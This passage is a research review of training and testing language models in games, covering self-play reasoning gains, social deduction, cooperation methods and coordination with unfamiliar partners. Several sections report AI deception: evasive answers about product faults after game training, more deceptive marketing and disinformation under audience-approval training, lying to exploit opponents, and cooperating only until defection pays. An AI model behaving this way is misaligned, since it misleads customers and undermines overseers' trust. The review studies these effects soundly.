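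The zero-sum model failed to reach a deal in about 95 percent of preliminary games with people. It had learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of the items it wanted. Two copies of the model can still agree if both follow this rule, but the rule fails with a partner who doesn't. Liao and colleagues attribute the problem to the scarcity of successful deals, which left the model few examples to learn from, some of them odd. The reward also partly explains the low agreement rate, because any deal that gives one player a positive score gives the other a negative one, and refusing carries no penalty. The result shows that language models can still develop private conventions, but it does not show that competition makes them unable to cooperate. Liao and colleagues report no test of the zero-sum model in the cooperative version of the game.

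### Learning to reason by winning

Later researchers used competitive games mainly to improve reasoning. In Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, one model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a zero-sum trading game. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then its move. The reward comes only at the end, and is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training then makes everything the model wrote in that seat more or less likely, in proportion to:

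advantage = result − recent average result for that game and seat

Suppose the player who moves first averages 0.4 and the other averages −0.4. Subtracting these averages from a score of 1 for a win leaves 0.6 if the model moved first and 1.4 if it moved second, so it gets little credit for the luck of moving first. Without a separate average for each position, the model gradually stopped reasoning, and the text it wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

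Playing the games improved the model's mathematics, even though the games contain no school mathematics. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent across eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7 percent. A model that had already had extensive training in reasoning gained much less, from 60.4 to 61.8 percent. Liu and colleagues found that habits such as working through cases one by one became more common in the games and also appeared in the model's mathematical solutions.

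Self-play worked better than training against a fixed opponent. A model trained against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning no games to winning 62.5 percent, but its progress on reasoning levelled off as it learned to exploit that opponent. A model trained by self-play kept winning about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself, so it always had a suitable challenge.

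SPIRAL's three games are a narrow curriculum, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write more. One model describes the rules of a new two-player zero-sum game, and another writes the code for them. A fixed part of the program assigns the rewards and controls hidden information, so the new code cannot change either. A model from a different family then programs the same rules independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever differ on an outcome. This process added 26 games to the original three, and changes to rules, board sizes and notation produced 336 variants.

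With so many variants, the model rarely plays any one often enough for a reliable average result. GameSmith therefore plays each selected game five times per update. It compares each result with a blend of the average of the other four and a prediction based on games with similar features.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.5 percent on GameSmith's 13 reasoning tests. Training it to imitate a larger model playing the games against itself raised the average to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Imitation therefore accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. Imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's three games alone gave 60.6, so the extra games added about two points at that stage. Across four models, self-play after imitation added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

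All these scores measure individual skill. A model that reasons better may be a more useful assistant, but neither study paired a model with a partner who shared its reward. Li and colleagues trained only on zero-sum games, and Liu and colleagues left cooperative games to future work.

### Does Hanabi make a better colleague than poker?

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, came closer to testing cooperation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker, a small version of Hanabi, or all three. They then put the models into two systems in which language models answer questions by talking to each other. In the competitive one, a model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. In the cooperative one, AutoGen, the models work towards an answer together. These are the average percentages of correct answers over seven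 tests, mostly of mathematics:

| Training | Alone | Debate | Cooperative system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

According to the paper, models trained on competitive games excel in debate, and the model trained on Hanabi excels in the cooperative system. The debate scores fit this claim, although the two competitive models led the Hanabi model by only 0.8 and 1.3 points. The cooperative scores fit it less well, because the poker model tied with the Hanabi model.

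The Hanabi model beat the tic-tac-toe model by 1.4 points in the cooperative system. But this lead depends on four questions, two from a 30-question test and two from a 40-question test, and these small tests count as much towards the average as the large ones. On the other five tests, the tic-tac-toe model did as well or slightly better.

Comparing each model's gains when working alone and in the cooperative system helps to separate skill from teamwork. Training on Hanabi, a cooperative game, added 1.3 points alone and 2.4 in the cooperative system, which could mean that it taught some cooperation. But training on poker, a competitive game, added only 0.6 points alone and also 2.4 in the cooperative system. The mixed-game model did best in each system, 3.5 and 3.0 points above the original model. The differences between training methods are too small to show that a cooperative game makes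 models better at working with others, though competitive training did not make them worse at it.

The games give similar evidence. The tic-tac-toe model, which had never trained on a cooperative game, scored 50.5 on a normalised scale in small Hanabi, compared with 55.6 for the model trained on small Hanabi. Its Hanabi score rose as it trained on tic-tac-toe. But Yuan and colleagues measured these scores in self-play, and Hanabi is the game in which self-play scores have been most misleading about play with strangers. None of their tests included people.

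### Teams with a traitor

Winning some team games requires both cooperation and deceit. In Werewolves, two werewolves who know each other's identity hide among four villagers and kill one player each night. One villager, the Seer, learns each night whether a chosen player is a werewolf. By day everybody speaks, then votes on whom to execute. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on this and two similar games, then tested them on those games and three new ones.

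The models first learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the team won and a penalty for badly formatted moves. The system played each starting position eight times and reinforced what the model had written in the games that went better than average. It also penalised the model for straying far from the version trained by imitation.

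The researchers compared three ways of filling the seats. The learning model could play one seat beside frozen copies of its earlier self, play its whole team, or play both teams. In the first two cases, Google's larger Gemma-3-27B was the opponent. The table shows the percentage of games that Qwen3-4B won against Gemma, at different points in training:

| Training | Practised games | New games |
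|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Imitation only | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| One seat, 180 steps | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Whole team, 180 steps (120 for new games) | 80.3 | 46.7 |
| Both teams, 40 steps | 68.6 | 42.8 |

Training both teams broke down after about 90 steps, when the model began writing until it reached its length limit. All 12 runs that trained a single seat finished without breaking down this way, which is good evidence that single-seat training is more stable. The evidence that it prepares models better for new games is weaker. When He and colleagues repeated the main run, its score on new games peaked at 51.4 percent and fell to 38.1 percent by step 180, below the score for whole-team training. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 45.8 percent at the end, so the typical gain over imitation may be closer to 6 points than 15.

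The training changed how the majority side worked together. In practised games, its players voted against a hidden enemy 82 percent of the time, up from 63 percent after imitation. In new games, the rate rose from 47 to 64 percent. Seers more often told the others what they had learned, and the share of speeches calling for a vote against a named player rose from 8 to 32 percent. Against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never played, the majority side's win rate rose from 40.8 to 57.2 percent.

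In these tests, though, the trained model controlled every seat on its team, so it was coordinating with copies of itself. The copies sometimes coordinated by repeating each other. In one game, the Seer said it seemed suspicious that two players were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the speech almost word for word, and all four voted out a werewolf. Echoing a teammate may be an efficient signal between copies, but a human teammate could easily mistake it for a malfunction or a trick.

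With training, the share of the hidden side's speeches that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 34 percent, while plain false statements fell from 13 to 8 percent. This change seems to have helped against Gemma, where the hidden side's win rate rose from 51.9 to 74.4 percent, but not against Qwen3.8-27B, where it stayed at 37.5 percent.

Another 60 steps of training raised the model's win rate in practised games to 85.6 percent but lowered it in new games from 54.4 to 44.7 percent. The model's speeches became more formulaic, and it lost some skills. For example, in the new game Resistance, where spies win by sabotaging missions, the model had sabotaged missions 98 percent of the time when it could as a spy, but now did so only 60 percent of the time.

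### From bluffing to customer service

He and colleagues also checked whether habits from these games carry over to an assistant's work. They used AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. Another language model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human in 290 dialogues and judged the replies.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Conceals or evades | States a falsehood |
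|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on the games reduced outright lies but increased evasion, and the share of truthful replies did not change significantly from the version trained by imitation. The model shifted the same way within the games, where it came to prefer deception that nobody could check. These results do not show that the games made the model more dishonest overall, since the original model lied outright twice as often as the final version. But for a real customer, an evasive answer about a faulty product may do as much harm as a lie and be harder to notice. A test with people could measure how often they notice the evasion.

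### When every model looks after itself

Teammates in Werewolves share a reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies games where each player has its own reward and can increase it in the short run by acting selfishly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player always earns more in a given round by defecting, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

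The researchers also designed Trust-and-Split, a game with conversation. Each round, both players receive a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then says how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Over many rounds, both do best by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

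With ordinary reinforcement learning, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in self-play. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. Their earlier training on human text and good conduct did not prevent this. Rewarding each model for the pair's total produced generous players, but greedy players could exploit them, much as in Melting Pot's Stag Hunt.

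Piche and colleagues' remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how much credit an action receives:

credit = A₁ + β × γ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages)

A₁ is how much better than expected the agent does after the action, and A₂ is the same for the other player. The discount γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose βγ is 1 and an action loses the agent 1 point but gains the other player 1. If the agent's earlier values of A₁ add up to 2, the credit is −1 + 2 = 1, so training encourages the action. If they add up to −2, the credit is −1 − 2 = −3, so training discourages it. The agent learns to help partners when it has done better than expected and to hold back when it has done worse. It also practises against older versions of itself.

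These are average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Training | With its own kind | With a greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary, summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5, while the greedy player gets 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2, while the greedy player gets 30.0 |

The remedy gives up some of the gains of full cooperation in exchange for protection against greed. The researchers also trained new models to exploit fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, the new model profited by deception, sometimes insisting that scissors beat rock. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model ended up cooperating. The method is not yet reliable. It failed on a model from another family, and two of eight training runs still produced greedy models.

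Piche and colleagues tested only models, not people. Reciprocity suits an agent that represents one party in dealings with others, such as a company's purchasing agent. It suits an assistant less well, because users should not have to earn the assistant's cooperation.

### How cooperative are models to begin with?

Language models differ widely in how readily they cooperate, even without extra training on games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games against each other and against simple programs. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores in games that require only coordination varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85, so general ability at games doesn't explain the gap.

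New versions of a model can cooperate much more or much less than old ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each company trains its models. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, or whether competitive self-play played any role. It suggests that results from one small Qwen model may not apply to other models.

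The last round of a ten-round game shows how players behave when nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in earlier studies. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Gemini's behavior resembles Ngo's prediction that an agent may behave well only until it can gain more by stopping, but refusing to cooperate in the last round is also the textbook strategy. Affonso tested no people, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the study.

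### Winning over an audience

Assistants more often have to satisfy people than defeat an opponent, but they can also compete to satisfy people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the winning version, and the other also trained it to predict what the audience would think of each version.

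GPT-4o then checked the results for five kinds of bad behaviour. Across two models and two training methods, bad behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Both exceptions were in Llama's posts, where that share fell from 7.8 percent to 6.6 with one method and 5.5 with the other.

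The paper's summary presents this as a trade-off, in which a 6.3 percent rise in sales accompanies a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 percent is a relative increase, with the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rising from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. The trade-off did not always hold, since Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40 to 57 percent in relative terms while its pitches became hardly any more successful.

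El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), so what the model learned from a simulated audience also worked on humans. The increase in misrepresentation is far too small to explain most of that advantage, unless GPT-4o missed many subtler exaggerations. The results therefore suggest that a model could keep most of its persuasiveness without the added falsehoods if its training penalised them. Training on audience approval alone doesn't penalise them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so a buyer's disappointment would lower the model's reward.

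## Coordination policies written by language models, and what tests with bots show (2026)

In the studies above, language models chose every move themselves. Researchers can also have a model write a program that plays the game, then run the program without the model. Two 2026 studies by overlapping teams did this in games with a shared reward and no opponents. The first found that language models coordinated badly even in very simple games. In the second, newer models beat every earlier method in much harder games. But the second study's programs only played with other programs, so its relevance to human partners depends on how well such tests predict results with people.

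### Failure in a simple game

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of nine small games, including the cat-and-dog game from *Off-Belief Learning*, and told them to prepare for independently developed partners. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice and a Bob she has never played with have no agreed code for the light, so she should give up points to show him the pet, which leaves the pair with a certain 5 points.

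Five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote programs for both roles in a single attempt. Alice and Bob averaged 9.75 points when they came from the same program, 2.41 when from two programs by the same model, and −0.51 when from programs by different models.

Most programs used the light but assigned it different meanings. Some paired "cat", which comes first in the alphabet, with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which paired "cat" with "off". When the models chose moves directly, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was better but still used the light. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite meaning "the natural convention".

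A short written rule largely fixed the problem. The models were told to avoid any signal that an equally good one could replace, and any division of roles that the players could swap without loss. This raised the average score between different models' programs to 4.46. But the rule hurt performance in a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a code. When GPT-5.2 chose moves directly and played with a copy of itself, its score fell from 83 points to 50 because it gave up points to reveal the answer in every round.

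Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show the pet only 11 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, did so 74 percent of the time.

### Programs that the model can test and revise

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave models a chance to try out their programs. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run code. Each run went as follows:

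1. The researchers put a task description in a sandbox, a closed workspace on a computer. It explained the rules, rewards and available actions, and asked for a policy that would work with independently written partners. It suggested no strategies, and the agent had no access to the internet or the game's source code.
2. The agent wrote a program for every role in the game.
3. It ran trial games in which the program played with itself.
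4. It revised the program and recorded the reason for each change in a log.
5. Within two hours, it chose the version it thought would do best with strangers, even if another version had a higher self-play score.

Every run began in a fresh session, with a reworded description and no access to earlier runs. The model's network never changed, so everything it learned was stored in the program and the log. The agent could not measure how well its program played with strangers, so it had to anticipate their behaviour. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own test partners, some using different signals and some playing at half speed.

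The researchers then paired programs from six separate runs of each model. These are the average cross-play scores in Gessler and colleagues' OvercookedV2:

| Task | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Protocol, simple | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Protocol, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
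| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |

In the wide protocol task, the best earlier method was Fictitious Co-Play. Programs by different models also worked together, including models from different companies. But Claude Opus 5's programs for the wide protocol task scored 209 with themselves and 120 with programs from its other runs, and those by the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 4 in cross-play.

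Results have improved since the earlier study both because the models are better and because they can revise their programs. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single attempt still beat the strongest reinforcement learning method in nine of ten tasks. In 25 of 30 comparisons across three models, programs revised after trial games had higher cross-play scores than those written in a single attempt.

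When Chirra and colleagues asked the models to maximize self-play score instead, stronger models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. More capable models are evidently also better at inventing private conventions.

### How the programs adapt to a partner

In the grounded tasks, a program written by GPT-6 Astra takes a penalty to show its partner the recipe when it is time to start a new soup or when the partner adds a wrong ingredient. The program also estimates how quickly its partner works and adjusts its own timing.

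In the protocol tasks, where the cooks have to work out a signal during play, one of Claude Fable 5.1's programs places markers on counters to indicate the recipe. If the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the partner adds the wrong ingredient, the program tries another arrangement, up to four times. Another Fable program assigns probabilities to 17 explanations of the partner's behaviour, including that the partner is not sending useful signals, and updates them based on how the signals change around each delivery.

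Some of GPT-6 Astra's programs adapt both as sender and as cook. The sender records which signals led to the right ingredient and uses them again. If a signal changes while food is already in the pot, the cook treats the change as a correction. Each program's code is fixed before the game, but it stores what happens during play, so it can learn a convention with a new partner.

It is unclear how well this would work with people. A person may put something on a counter for no particular reason, or take more than 20 steps to understand a signal. Fable found no harmful switches between signals in its own tests with half-speed partners, but those partners were also programs, which are more consistent than people.

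### Did the models already know the games?

Because the models might have read about OvercookedV2 before the study, Chirra and colleagues asked them to name its six tasks, explain the coordination problems and draw the kitchens. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the tasks or explain any of the problems. Two Claude models named all six tasks, but no model drew any kitchen exactly.

The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In the first, programs written by four models averaged 45 to 69 points in cross-play, compared with 31 for ordinary self-play. In the second, the programs averaged 59 to 77, compared with 36. These results make it unlikely that the models were just recalling solutions, although a model can use something it has read without being able to recite it.

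General knowledge may still help programs from separate runs to agree, since the language models that wrote them learned from much the same text. This need not be a flaw in a partner for people, who also rely on shared ideas about what actions mean. Whether it is a flaw depends on how well the models' ideas match those of the person playing.

### Yokai, and written conventions in Hanabi

In Yokai, two players arrange face-down cards into groups of the same colour without talking. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in secret, moves one card, then reveals or places a hint. The players can end the game when they think the groups are complete.

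With nine cards and a record of what each player had seen, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. When players had to remember the cards themselves, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9, while the earlier methods scored close to zero. In an earlier study, pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games of this version. The programs therefore scored higher with each other than people did, but no program has played the game with a human partner.

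In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues tested programs with and without a written guide to the H-Group conventions, which many human players use. One rule, for example, says which card a player will normally discard next, so that a teammate can save it with a hint. The researchers also created a hybrid by training a neural network through self-play to maximise:

self-play return + λ × average of log(probability the network gives to the program's action)

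With λ set to 0.2, the penalty keeps the network close to the program's conventions while it learns to play better. The network can also keep track of a long history of hints, which the researchers think is hard to write into code. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used the same kind of penalty for driving, to keep a network close to the behavior of recorded drivers instead of a program.

They tested the results with two kinds of bot, the human proxies from AH2AC2 and the Will-Hanabi bot, which hobbyists built to follow the H-Group conventions. These are the average scores in two-player games:

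| Method | Separate runs | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid from Astra's programs | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

With the guide, Fable's programs came close to the 21.05 that the Will-Hanabi bot scores with a copy of itself, and the hybrid exceeded it. Fable also did fairly well with this bot without the guide, probably in part because it already knew the conventions. In a separate quiz, it earned 86 percent of the points for recalling them. However, the guide slightly lowered Fable's score with the human proxies, perhaps because not all of the people whose games were used to train the proxies followed the guide's basic rules.

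The study's most useful result for human partners may be that agents can follow written conventions, because people could then tell an agent how they play instead of supplying thousands of recorded games. But the study had no live human partners, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of safe or effective real-world coordination with people.

### What four kinds of test can miss

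Inter-seed cross-play takes little effort and quickly exposes private conventions, but two runs of one method may share a convention that other partners don't use. In Hanabi, high-entropy self-play had the best cross-play score of the methods in the table but the worst score with the human proxies, below even ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues proposed cross-play as a first filter, and these results support using it only for that purpose.

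Held-out bots come from other training methods or from human programmers, so they can expose habits that all runs of one method share. But the result depends on which bots the researchers choose. For example, Off-Belief Learning and Fable without the guide scored almost the same with the human proxies, but with the Will-Hanabi bot, Fable scored nearly three times as much.

Human proxies are closer to people, but they reproduce the habits of a particular group and do not learn from their partner during a game. Further training to make them stronger can also remove human habits. To check for this, Dizdarević and colleagues paired their proxies with policies that only copied human moves. In three-player games, two of these weak policies and one proxy reached median scores of at least 17, which suggests that the proxies still used compatible conventions. The average scores were much lower, so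 some games went badly. Because the check compares one model of human play with another, it could also miss a mistake common to both.

Only tests with live partners provide direct evidence, but they usually involve a few dozen people who play for a few minutes. People also learn during the experiment and work around an agent's faults, which can make a bad partner look better. A score does not show whether the person or the agent adapted, so researchers also need to ask participants about the experience and measure things such as collisions. The results of even a good study may not apply to more experienced players or to pairs that play together for weeks.

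Four Overcooked studies allow a comparison between cross-play and live partners:

| Study | Best in cross-play | Best score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | State blocking | State blocking, in all five kitchens |
| Zhang and colleagues | CECP | CECP, with 73 people in two kitchens |
| You and colleagues | Their curriculum method, in all five kitchens | The same method, except in the hardest kitchen |
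| Jha and colleagues | CEC | E3T |

In Kang and colleagues' study, state blocking also came first with held-out bots and human proxies, so all four tests had the same winner. This is encouraging, but in the first three studies the winner was the researchers' own new method. Researchers may be more likely to publish a method when it wins every test, so these studies could overstate how often different tests produce the same winner.

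The last study is the clearest case of disagreement. Kang and colleagues' results make it less likely that the reversal arose because Jha and colleagues averaged cross-play over five kitchens but tested people in only two. Kang and colleagues found that CEC also scored higher than E3T in cross-play in both of those kitchens, by 52 to 38 in Counter Circuit and 175 to 98 in Coordination Ring. E3T agents seem to coordinate better with people than with each other, relative to CEC agents. Participants still preferred CEC, which scores alone would not have shown.

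### Giving bots human limits

Tests with bots could better predict results with humans if the bots had some of the same limits as people. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built such bots for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The two players share a reward. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

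The bots see the game about 80 to 110 milliseconds late, and their actions take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. They then have to wait before acting again. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. A bot with a 10 percent threshold for speed does not detect an increase from 2 to 2.1, but does detect one from 2 to 2.2. Each bot has its own delays and thresholds, so the population is varied without any extra reward for unusual behaviour.

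In a pilot study, researchers compared bots with 20 people playing alone, using 22 features of play. The distance from people was 4.12 for the limited bots and 7.41 for ordinary bots, compared with 1.19 between two random halves of the human group. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited bots 1.62 times and the ordinary bots 6.12 times. But the limited bots corrected a tilt in less than half the time people took, and they left the controls alone less often than people did. The limited bots are therefore more like people than ordinary bots are, but still easy to tell apart from people.

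Simmons and colleagues then trained agents to control the main engine alongside different kinds of partner, and tested them with new partners of every kind:

| Partners in training | Score with new partners of that kind | Score with the other three kinds | Average over all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots with human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | 250.8 |
| Population of ordinary bots | 277.9 | 242.9 | 251.7 |
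| Fictitious Co-Play bots | 280.1 | 232.6 | 244.4 |
| A partner learning alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 | 227.7 |

The agents in the first row did better with other kinds of partner mainly because the limited bots were the hardest partners for all agents. When agents met the same unfamiliar partners, those trained with limited bots did about as well as those trained with a population or with Fictitious Co-Play, but not better.

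The researchers plan to have 100 people play alone and with all four kinds of agent, to test whether cross-play rankings hold with human partners. The three leading methods average within eight points of each other, so a different order among them would be only weak evidence against cross-play. The results with the limited bots allow a clearer prediction, because with those bots, agents trained with limited partners led the Fictitious Co-Play agents by about 21 points. If people respond to the agents as the limited bots do, a similar gap should appear in the study.
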